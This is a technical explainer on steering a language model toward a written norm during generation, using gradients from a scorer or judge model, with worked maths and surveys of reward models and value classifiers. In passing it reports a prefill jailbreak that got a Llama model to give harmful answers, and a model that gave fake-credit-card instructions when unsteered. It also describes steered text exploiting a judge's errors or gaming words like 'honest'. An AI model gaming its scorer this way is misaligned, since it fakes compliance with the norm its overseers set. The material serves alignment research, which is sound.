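# Steering a language model towards a stated norm during generation, using gradients from a learned scorer

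## How a language model picks its words, and how a score can shift the choice

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters the numbers inside it. In steering at generation time, a second model scores the text while the first model writes, and an algorithm uses the score to shift the probabilities for the next piece. The numbers inside the first model stay the same. The score can measure agreement with a norm, meaning a value or rule written in words, such as "do not deceive the reader". In the gradient-based version, the algorithm calculates how a slight change in the first model's output would affect the score, then makes the change that raises it.

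Most published systems use a reward model rather than a scorer that measures agreement with a written norm. A reward model is a learned model that rates a reply for general quality or safety, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of replies. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of scorer, but experimental success with a reward model is no evidence that a written norm would work as well.

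### Tokens, logits and sampling

The pieces are tokens, each a word or a part of a word. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them. For every token v in the vocabulary the model computes a logit z(v), a raw number that may be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

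p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u

Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it cancels in the division. A logit is therefore the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that all the tokens share.

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, can serve as the logits. Greedy decoding picks A every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths equal the probabilities. The program then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next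 position.

Temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The program divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and with T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. No temperature above zero removes a token, and a real vocabulary has a long tail of implausible ones. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ calculates, a reply of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one of them. Many systems therefore use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero.

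### Gradients and frozen models

The weights of a model are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input to a calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the result would change if that input moved slightly. If the three tokens have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the average score of a token drawn from the toy model is 0.5. The slope of that average with respect to a token's logit equals the token's probability times the gap between its own score and the average, so the gradient is −0.30 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.15 for C. A small step along the gradient raises the average by lowering A's logit and raising the other two by equal amounts. B and C have the same slope, even though C's score is twice B's, because the model chooses C so seldom that a small change to its logit moves little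 probability. These slopes hold only near the starting point, so algorithms take small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

Training uses gradients too, but there the inputs that move are the weights. In steering, the weights stay put and the logits move.

### The steered distribution

Write x for the prompt, y for a complete reply, and p(y|x) for the probability that the frozen model gives to that reply. Let s(x,y,n) be the score for how well the reply agrees with the norm n. The aim of steering is to draw replies from a new distribution:

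p*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(λ · s(x,y,n)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. λ is the steering strength. At λ = 0 the formula gives the original model's probabilities, and as λ grows, the probability concentrates on high-scoring replies.

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it is the exact answer to a reasonable question: how can the average score rise as far as possible without the text drifting too far from what the model would have written? The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution q and the original p,

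KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The steered distribution p* is the q that maximises

average score under q − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p)

The proof takes one line. Multiply the objective by λ and gather the logarithms, leaving out the prompt and the norm for brevity:

λ · Σ q(y)·s(y) − KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( p(y)·exp(λ·s(y)) / q(y) ) = log Z − KL(q‖p*)

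Log Z does not depend on q. The last term can only lower the total, and it is zero only when q equals p*, so every other distribution does worse. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same solution for a reward model, writing β where the formula above has 1/λ. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives ordinary sampling in a similar way. It shows that softmax at temperature T is the distribution that maximises the average logit plus T times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the choice is. Replacing the logit with log p + λ·s and setting T to 1 gives the steering formula.

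If we treat each of the three tokens as a complete reply, the formula at λ = 1 multiplies 0.6 by 1, 0.3 by 2.718 and 0.1 by 7.389. The products are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

| Steering strength λ | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
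| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.69 |

At λ = 1 the objective is 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77 when computed from unrounded values. Leaving the model alone would give 0.50. Always choosing C would give the top score of 2 but a divergence of 2.30, so the objective would be −0.30. The table also shows that raising the average score takes more divergence per point as the score climbs. The first quarter-point adds 0.07 nats, while moving from λ = 1 to λ = 3 raises the score by about 0.8 points and adds a further 1.4 nats.

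The method adds λ times each token's score to that token's logit, giving −0.51, −0.20 and −0.30, and then applies softmax as usual. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives this as the general form of methods that use a reward to guide generation token by token.

Some researchers, including Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cap the KL divergence and maximise the average score within that limit, which amounts to choosing the penalty weight λ indirectly. The cap matters because a learned score is only a measurable proxy for what people really want, and past a certain divergence the true quality can stall or fall even as the score rises.

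*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that the formula only redistributes probability among replies the model already supports. Softmax gives every text some probability, so in principle every reply stays available. In practice, a reply with a probability of one in a billion needs λ·s to be about 21 higher than that of a likely reply to become equally probable. If the program uses top-p sampling to truncate the vocabulary before adding the scores, no score can bring back a deleted token.

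### Why the formula fails for whole replies

Z is easy to compute by hand with three tokens, but computing it for real replies is infeasible because it requires a score for every possible reply. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 different replies of a hundred tokens, a number with about 470 digits.

Working token by token avoids the giant sum, but the score applies to a finished text. A reply that begins "The treatment is safe" might be a lie, or it might continue "according to its manufacturer, although two trials found otherwise". The exact steered probability of a next token is proportional to its original probability times the average of exp(λ·s) over all the ways the frozen model might finish the reply after that token. Estimating that average means completing the text many times for every candidate token, at every position.

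One remedy is to train another network to predict the final score from a partial reply. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, trained such a network to approximate the reward that a reward model gave the finished reply. The result is an approximation even when the predictions are right on average, because the exponential of an average score is smaller than the average of the exponentials whenever the possible endings differ in score. In their sentiment task of writing positive film reviews, the predictor barely helped when used to adjust single tokens, but it did much better when used to rank longer chunks of text.

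Best-of-N avoids both difficulties by sampling N complete replies from the frozen model, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. It doesn't need to compute Z or score unfinished text. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also describes a soft version, which picks one of the N replies at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be chosen. If the weights are exp(λ·s), this is the steering formula applied to the N sampled replies instead of all possible replies.

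Best-of-N doesn't use earlier draws to improve later ones, so the tenth reply has only a one-in-ten chance of beating the previous nine, and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calculate in *∇-Reasoner* that for N = 8, 66% of the draws fail to improve on the best so far. The method also depends on how often the base model produces good replies. If only one reply in a thousand is good, 64 draws will find one about 6% of the time. This dependence is Lin and Zhang's main criticism of the method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026). They attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by writing the opening of a harmful answer for it, and the attack succeeded 54.0% of the time. Best-of-64, with a general reward model as the scorer, reduced this to 34.3%.

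Gradients are meant to supply the missing direction. Wang and colleagues observe that reward models are themselves neural networks, so a program can compute the slope of the score as well as its value. Scoring a hundred-token draft yields a single number, but the gradient of that number contains a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the draft, or five million slopes for a vocabulary of 50,000. Each slope is a rough estimate of how substituting that token at that position would change the score of the whole text. The estimate is rough because slopes describe small changes, and swapping one word for another is not a small change.

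### Steering compared with fine-tuning

The established alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further, changing its weights until it produces high-scoring replies unaided. Fine-tuning often maximises the same objective, the average score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. But it fixes the scorer and its strength in advance, so changing either normally requires a new training run.

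An operator can change the strength λ at generation time without retraining anything, so each user or task could have a different value. Liu, Guo and colleagues did this by blending the logits of an ordinary model with those of a version trained on human preferences, which stood in for an explicit reward. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the blended model gave instructions at a strength of 0 and warned against the idea at 1. At 10 it still gave the warning, but its sentences began to lose coherence. With a scorer that reads a written norm, the operator could also change the norm from one request to the next, though someone would still have to train the scorer once.

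Steering adds computation to every reply. Liu, Guo and colleagues report that blending two models' logits doubles generation time and memory. The method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues runs three models for each token and a fourth at the end of each chunk. Gradient methods add a backward pass, which computes the gradients, and in the basic form of Wang and colleagues' system, every optimisation step runs a backward pass through two large models. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at the start but adds none during generation, so it is probably more efficient for one fixed norm and many requests. Steering makes more sense where norms vary between users or change often.

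The choice of method also depends on what access the user has. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that methods that work on single tokens generally need the model's logits or next-token probabilities. Most users reach a model through an interface that only takes in and returns text, which is enough for best-of-N. Gradient methods also need the scorer's weights, because the program must run the scorer backwards. Wang and colleagues' version further requires the scorer and the language model to share a vocabulary.

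## Turning a written norm into a score that can be differentiated

The steering formula needs a score s(x,y,n) for how well a reply y agrees with a norm n. Best-of-N can use any such score, but gradient methods need one that changes smoothly as the text changes. Three kinds of existing model might supply it, but each needs some adapting because researchers built them for other purposes, mostly to measure values in text or to train chatbots.

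### A classifier for a fixed list of values

The simplest design fixes the list of norms before training. The usual list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values names ten broad goals, including benevolence, security, tradition and power. A later version has 19. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, used a classifier based on Schwartz's values to check whether a prompt could make a chatbot express a chosen value. Their classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that labels a text instead of continuing it. It takes a sentence and the name of one Schwartz value, and returns 1 if the sentence is aligned with the value, −1 if it goes against the value, and 0 if it is neutral. The training data came from ValueNet, a dataset of short texts labelled in a similar way.

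A label of 1, 0 or −1 has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the input either leaves the label unchanged or makes it jump. But a classifier normally computes a logit for each possible label, then reports the label with the largest logit. The logits change smoothly, so a steering program would use them instead of the label.

The fixed list of Schwartz values is a harder limitation to overcome, because it doesn't include norms such as "Do not deceive the reader". An operator who wanted to enforce that norm would have to choose the nearest value, perhaps benevolence, but a kind lie might score well on benevolence. Adding honesty as a separate value would require new labelled examples and another round of training.

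### A model that reads the norm and the text together

Textual entailment, an old task in language processing, is deciding whether one text supports another. To test whether a reply satisfies a principle, the first text can be the reply and the second the claim that it does. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained reward models this way. The models take a prompt, a reply and a written principle, and output yes or no. Because the principle is part of the input, a user can write a new one without retraining the model.

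The training data came from written feedback by more than 7,000 people on pairs of replies to 40,821 prompts, usually a paragraph per reply. A language model, DeepSeek V3, read each comment, listed the principles behind it, and recorded whether the reply met each one. It had to cite the words in the comment that supported its answer, because early checks showed that it often invented principles otherwise. The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of that reply had raised something close to it, which cut 1.2 million candidates to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the results, and the majority agreed with the extracted answer 88.9% of the time.

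These principles are mostly about good writing. Of the 1,414 distinct principles, more than half are a single word, and the most common are clarity, accuracy and relevance. Accuracy is closely related to honesty, but a model can learn little from these principles about what counts as manipulation or betrayal. If a model trained on them does well on tests of general quality, that is therefore only weak evidence of how well it handles moral norms.

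A yes-or-no scorer has one advantage over an ordinary reward model. It has a natural midpoint, where yes and no are equally likely, which helps the operator judge when a reply agrees with the norm well enough to stop steering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on choices between pairs gives scores that are meaningful only in comparison with other replies to the same prompt. A score of −14.5 could be good for one prompt and bad for another. This doesn't affect the steered distribution, since a constant that depends only on the prompt cancels when we divide by Z, but it leaves the operator without a reference point for deciding when to stop.

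### Reward models that write out their judgement

The third design is a language model that takes principles in plain language and writes an assessment. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes a principle, a prompt and several candidate replies. It writes out its reasoning, then a score for each reply, then a ranking. The researchers wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with 85% of the reward for matching a reference assessment and 15% for correct formatting.

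To produce the reference judgements for the benchmark that accompanies the model, four large language models scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle, and an algorithm looked for a ranking that most of the four supported. Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. The two agreed 89% of the time.

DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, also writes a critique, from which a program extracts a score of 1 to 10 for each reply. However, the finished model generates its own principles for each question instead of taking them from the user. An early experiment suggested that good principles improve judgements. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, a version of the Gemma model scored 59.1 with no principles, 64.0 with its own principles,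 and 68.0 when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct judgements. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. Because the filter used the right answers, the filtered scores show what the best principles could achieve, rather than what a user's first attempt would. As published, DeepSeek-GRM measures general quality using principles it generates, so its results are not evidence about agreement with a norm that somebody else has written.

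Both models are awkward to use for gradient steering, even with a suitable norm. Suppose a model writes, "The reply hides the side effects, so it gets 3 out of 10," and a program extracts the 3. The model makes a dozen or more discrete token choices to produce that score. A very small change in the reply's numerical representation slightly changes the probabilities of the critique's words, but the words and the score stay the same. A larger change eventually alters one word, and everything after it may change, including the score. The score's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the score jumps.

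Averaging the score over every critique the model might write would make it smooth, but the average is another sum over all possible texts, which is what made Z infeasible. A program could estimate the slope from a sample of critiques, but the estimate would be noisy, and each sample would require writing a whole critique. The program could also hold one critique fixed and compute how the probability of the closing "3" depends on the reply. This would capture the reply's direct influence on the digit but miss any influence through the reasoning, and that indirect influence is presumably the purpose of having the model write out its reasoning.

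### Reading the verdict from one token

A simpler way to restore the gradient is to drop the reasoning. The program asks a language model for a one-word answer on whether the text agrees with the norm, then reads the logits for that word without generating any text. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge in this way. The judge receives a sentence and a question, such as whether the sentence contains toxic language. The program runs the judge once and adds up the probabilities of "yes" with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The researchers used this score only to evaluate finished text. But computing the score doesn't require choosing a token, so a backward pass through the judge would give the score's gradient with respect to the judge's input.

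Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, did run that backward pass, with written criteria. Their judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a marking scheme, and returns the token True or False. The program then calculates the gradient of the logarithm of the verdict's probability with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. If e is the embedding of one token in the answer and g is the gradient at that position, the token's contribution is

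b = g · e

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a first-order estimate of how much the log-probability of the verdict depends on having that token there instead of an embedding of all zeros. A softmax over the contributions turns them into shares, and the program divides the reward for meeting the criterion among the tokens in those proportions.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this divided reward scored 68.9 on a test of academic questions, compared with 65.9 when trained with a single reward for the whole answer. A separate, stronger model graded the answers, so the gain was not just higher scores from the judge used in training. The experiment is good evidence that the gradient of a one-word verdict on a written criterion carries usable information about individual tokens. It doesn't show that the gradient can be used to pick better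 tokens to replace them, which steering requires. Moving from existing tokens to alternatives usually involves soft embeddings, which are weighted averages of token embeddings.

A judge that scores text in a single pass cannot work through a difficult case before answering. This may hardly matter for a norm like "do not use insults", but applying "do not mislead by leaving things out" requires detecting what is absent from the text.

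### Choosing the number to differentiate

Given a judge with two possible answers, a workable definition of the score is

s = log P(agree) − log P(disagree)

If each answer is a single token, both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so s is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If an answer has several spellings, the program adds their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The subtraction also removes a source of error. P(yes) alone rises when the judge gives less probability to other openings, such as "The" or "It", even if the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) stays the same.

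The plain probability has a worse problem, which is that its slope is close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. If yes and no are the only possible answers and m is the difference between their logits, then P(agree) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The slope of this probability with respect to m is P(1 − P), the slope of its logarithm is 1 − P, and the slope of s is 1 everywhere.

| Margin m | P(agree) | Slope of P | Slope of log P | Slope of s |
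|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1 |

At a margin of −6, the judge assigns a probability close to zero that the text follows the norm, so the text badly needs changing. The gradient of that probability is also close to zero, while the gradient of its logarithm is about 400 times as large. Raising the steering strength λ doesn't solve the problem, because a value large enough to move the text at −6 would push a hundred times harder once the margin reached zero.

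The plain probability also limits how strongly the formula can prefer one reply to another. If the score is P and λ is 1, a reply with P = 1 gets only about 2.7 times the weight, exp(λ·s), of a reply with P = 0. With log P as the score, the weight at λ = 1 is P itself, so by Bayes' rule the formula gives the distribution of the frozen model's replies conditional on a yes verdict from the judge.

The difference s rewards gains at the top of the scale more strongly than log P does. For two replies with agreement probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, the formula with log P favours the second by a factor of 1.1. With s, it weights each reply by its odds, 9 and 99, and so favours the second by a factor of 11. Steady pressure is useful while a text is violating the norm. Once the judge assigns a high probability of compliance, the same pressure mostly rewards whatever raises that probability further,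 including text that exploits the judge's errors. A simple precaution is to cap s, for instance at 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95.

If a classifier has a neutral label, the designer must also decide whether neutral text satisfies the norm. Suppose the classifier gives a text probabilities of 0.02 for aligned, 0.97 for neutral and 0.01 for opposed. The log probability of aligned minus that of opposed is 0.69, the same as for a text rated 0.66 aligned and 0.33 opposed, although the first text has almost nothing to do with the value. If the norm requires something positive, such as showing care, neutral text should count as a failure. Adding the neutral probability to the opposed one then gives a score of −3.9. If the norm is a prohibition, neutral text obeys it, and adding the neutral probability to the aligned one gives +4.6.

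The midpoint may also need moving. Classifiers for rare values seldom give high probabilities, so researchers often accept a label well below 0.5. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) subtract the log-odds of the acceptance threshold from the log-odds of the prediction. The resulting margin is positive exactly when the classifier would accept the label. With a threshold of 0.18, a prediction of 0.30 has a margin of about +0.67, compared with unadjusted log-odds of −0.85. They use the margin to choose sets of labels, not to steer text. In steering, subtracting the threshold's log-odds would leave the gradient unchanged because it is a constant, but the program could use it to decide where to set a ceiling.

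### Where the judgements come from

All these scorers depend on people's judgements of whether one text agrees with another. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presented an early and large collection of such judgements. It drew 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums about confessions and personal conflicts, the Dear Abby advice column, and a set of short stories. For each situation, crowd workers wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind. They were asked to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old. Each rule joins a judgement to an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The workers wrote 292,000 rules, averaging about ten words each.

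Workers then broke each rule down, picking out the action and recording, among other things, how good or bad it was, whether it was legal, and how much social pressure surrounded it. They also estimated, on a five-level scale, how many people would probably agree with the rule. There are 365,000 breakdowns for the 292,000 rules, so most rules have only one person's estimate. The researchers limited the study to English-speaking cultures in North America, and said that judgements of, for example, greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek would differ elsewhere.

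Several rules can apply to one situation and conflict with each other. For punching a friend who stole something, the collection includes the rules that injuring people is unacceptable, that people shouldn't steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that wanting revenge is OK. A scorer trained on the collection would learn many separate judgements but no way to settle conflicts between them.

The material is also poorly suited to judging replies. Each rule of thumb is about an action in a story, but an agreement scorer for steering has to judge a piece of writing, and the relevant action is often the writing itself. A model can learn from "lying to a friend is wrong" that a story about lying describes bad behaviour, but it may still fail to recognise a misleading product description. The data of Wang, Zeng and colleagues are closer to what is needed, because each verdict concerns a reply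 that a person had read.

### How accurate value detectors are

Researchers usually report the accuracy of value detectors as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a detector's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Abbo and Belpaeme measured an F1 of 0.66 for their DeBERTa classifier on ValueNet's test texts. The proportion of correct labels ranged from 0.51 for security to 0.82 for conformity. Guessing uniformly at random among the three labels would get 0.33. For conformity, however, the classifier's F1 is only 0.57 when the three labels count equally, so it probably does well on the most common label and poorly on the others.

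Scores are much lower when the detector has to identify the values itself. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested models on sentences from political news and manifestos. The models had to identify which of the 19 Schwartz values, if any, each sentence expressed, and about half the sentences expressed none. The best F1, averaged equally over the values, was 0.314, from a DeBERTa model that was also given the surrounding document and some retrieved definitions. Three general language models with no training on the task, the largest with 123 billion parameters, scored at most 0.241. The DeBERTa classifier in *Beyond Independent Labels* scored 0.293 on the same kind of data. Broader categories are easier, but the best result for telling apart two opposed groups of values in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*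 (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) was still only 0.58.

The scores of 0.66 and 0.31 come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that detectors got worse in 2026. In the first test, the program prompts the detector about one named value. In the second, the detector is given 19 possible values, some of them very rare, and the score weights rare values as heavily as common ones. Steering is more like the first task, since the operator supplies the norm. The general models in the second test date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger ones now exist, but gradient steering needs the scorer's weights, which rules out the leading closed models.

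Part of the error arises because people also disagree about how strongly a text expresses a value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly pieces of advice expressed each of the 19 values, and asked 51 people to rate some of the same advice. Over 3,060 pairs of ratings, the correlation between model and person was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers cite earlier work in which trained annotators also reached only moderate agreement about values in text. No scorer can match every reader, so an operator has to decide whose ratings it should match.

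For steering, the kind of error a scorer makes matters as much as the number of errors. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso describe a classifier mistaking a topic for a value. In one example, a European commissioner concedes that irregular arrivals must be handled better, which annotators labelled as an appeal to following rules. When the classifier also saw a retrieved passage about the security of society, it added that value, apparently because migration often comes up with it. The gradient of such a scorer would steer a text towards words about migration and policing, whether or not the text argued for security.

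### Stating, endorsing and complying

A text can mention a norm, approve of it, or obey it, and these don't have to go together. Suppose the norm is "do not deceive the reader", and a reader asks whether a food supplement works when two sound trials have found no effect.

| Reply | States the norm | Endorses it | Complies with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our editors have a rule against deceiving readers. The supplement works." | Yes | No | No |
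| "Nobody should ever deceive a reader. The supplement works." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Two trials found that the supplement has no effect." | No | No | Yes |
| "Some say it's wrong to deceive readers, and I disagree. But two trials found no effect." | Yes | No | Yes |

The operator wants the third reply. A scorer that has learned to link honesty with words about honesty will score the second higher, and its gradient will favour tokens such as "honest" and "truth". A learned scorer can easily make this mistake because the topic and the attitude appear together in most training text.

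Value datasets don't always distinguish between values presented as being realised and values presented as being held back. The annotators of the political sentences did, labelling each value "attained" or "constrained", but Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels into one that records only whether the value is present. This makes sense for studying which values people talk about. But a steering program that used the resulting classifier would give the same credit to a sentence about a city becoming safe and a sentence about a city becoming violent, since both concern security.

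A scorer needs a second label to distinguish recommending an action from mentioning it. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of language models with that of panellists on a popular Danish radio show, using 3,023 dilemmas sent in by listeners. A language model extracted every course of action that a reply mentioned and recorded whether the reply advised for or against it. "Do not buy this apple" becomes the action "buy this apple" with the label "not advised". Another model matched the actions across two replies, and the researchers counted how often the labels agreed. Two replies that discuss the same action but give opposite advice therefore count as a disagreement, whereas a measure of shared topics would count them as a match. Each step depends on extracted text, so no gradient passes through the procedure. It also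 measures what a reply recommends, not whether the reply itself follows a norm.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh instructed their rater that a concept name "can never increase the score by itself". The rater was to look only at the concrete recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning, and to give a text that merely names a value a low rating, usually 1 or 2 out of 6. The phrase "this supports benevolence" does not raise the score for benevolence unless the reply recommends caring for or helping particular people. They needed this rule because several of their methods put the names of the target values into the chatbot's instructions, and a chatbot could easily have repeated them.

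The human ratings are somewhat reassuring. When the instructions named two target values, people rated those values 0.19 points higher on the six-point scale than in ordinary replies, and their ratings of irrelevant values hardly moved. The effect is small, and neither it nor the correlation of 0.48, which applies to the whole prompt, isolates the contribution of the rule about names. The rule also covers only the values a reply states. A reply that recommends kindness to an aunt counts as expressing benevolence, even if it flatters the reader or invents a fact. For a norm about the reply's own conduct, the prompt would need a direct question about compliance.

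An operator could put the same rule into the prompt of a judge with open weights and read the yes and no logits as before, but the gradient might not reflect the rule. A judge may give the right verdict on ordinary text and still have a steep slope towards the word "honest". Its verdicts on ordinary text don't show how it responds to small, unnatural changes in its input. The operator could test this directly by adding the norm's name to texts that violate it and measuring how far s rises.

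### The nearest published systems

A brief search of the preprint server arXiv found no published system that uses gradients from a scorer that takes a written norm as input to adjust a language model's logits during generation. Such a system may exist elsewhere, but the combination is at least uncommon. The gradient methods of Wang, Cai and colleagues and of Lin and Zhang adjust text during generation, but their scorers are general reward models.

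*Grad2Reward* has the closest scoring method, in which a judge reads a written criterion and passes back a gradient for every token, but it uses that gradient to train the language model's weights. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) works during generation, changing a model's next-token predictions so that the text follows a written principle, without training the model. It is motivated by the observation that a model often follows a principle only partly when the principle is just placed in the prompt. It uses the model's own predictions given the principle rather than the gradient of a separate scorer.

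## Passing gradients through text made of discrete tokens

The margin between a judge's "yes" and "no" changes smoothly with the judge's numerical inputs, but steering has to change tokens, which are discrete. To score a draft, the program looks up each token in the scorer's embedding table and feeds the resulting vectors into the network. A slight change in the language model's logits usually leaves the chosen token, and so the score, unchanged. The gradient is therefore useless, for the same reason as with a classifier's label or a written critique. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) studied the same problem in artificial neurons that output only 0 or 1, in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*.

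Random sampling helps in principle because the average score over many draws changes smoothly with the logits. The exact slope for a token's logit is the token's probability times the gap between its score and the average, as in the three-token example earlier. But computing it requires scoring every token in the vocabulary, which takes 50,000 runs of the scorer for a single position. REINFORCE estimates the slope with less computation by sampling one token and multiplying its score by the gradient of its log-probability. The estimate is correct on average and needs no backward pass through the scorer, but individual estimates vary widely. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) states that their variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the sample. Most steering methods accept some bias, an error that averaging doesn't remove, to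 reduce this variance.

### Soft embeddings

A soft embedding replaces the chosen token with a weighted average of all the tokens:

e_soft = Σ q(k) · E(k)

Here q(k) is the language model's probability for token k, and E(k) is that token's embedding in the scorer's table. The average moves smoothly as the logits change. If R(e) is the score for an input e, and g is the gradient of R at e_soft, the chain rule gives the slope for the logit of token k:

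q(k) · g · (E(k) − e_soft)

This has the same form as the exact slope, with g · E(k) replacing the token's true score. One forward and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for all 50,000 tokens. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between embeddings.

A two-token vocabulary shows how badly that assumption can fail. Let each embedding be a single number, −1 for one token and +1 for the other, and let the scorer be R(e) = 1 − e². Both tokens score 0, so the choice between them makes no difference and the true slope is zero. If the +1 token has probability p, the soft embedding is 2p − 1 and its score is 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the soft embedding is 0.8 and the score is 0.36. Following the gradient lowers p to 0.5, where the soft embedding is 0 and the score reaches its maximum of 1. Neither token has an embedding of 0, so the score drops back to 0 when the program picks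 one.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a reward model has the same weakness because its training data contained only real tokens. A 60/40 blend of "safe" and "unsafe" is not a word, and training doesn't determine what score it should get. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, measured this error in a model that generates DNA. They compared two estimates of the expected reward with the reward of fully generated sequences. Feeding the model's probabilities straight into the scorer gave a biased estimate, even near the end of generation. Averaging the scores of sampled sequences was more accurate, and the error shrank as the number of samples rose from 5 to 50.

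### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator gives the scorer a real token but computes the gradient as if the input had been soft. Bengio and colleagues introduced it for binary neurons, describing it as a heuristic. For tokens, the input is

e = e_soft + stop(e_hard − e_soft)

where e_hard is the embedding of a token that the program has actually chosen, and stop() tells the program to treat its contents as a constant during the backward pass. The two soft terms cancel, so the scorer receives e_hard and the score is genuine. In the backward pass only the first term can vary, so the gradient reaches every token's logit through the soft embedding. Wang, Cai and colleagues use this device in ∇-Reasoner to adjust logits during generation.

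In the two-token example, the slope of R is −2 at +1 and +2 at −1, so the gradient pushes probability towards whichever token the program didn't draw. Extending a straight line from +1 with a slope of −2 gives the other token a score of 4, but its actual score is 0. At p = 0.9, the slope for the +1 token's logit is −0.36 when the program draws +1, which happens 90% of the time, and +0.36 when it draws −1. The average is −0.288, the same slope that the soft embedding gives, so the straight-through estimator corrects the score but not the direction of the average gradient.

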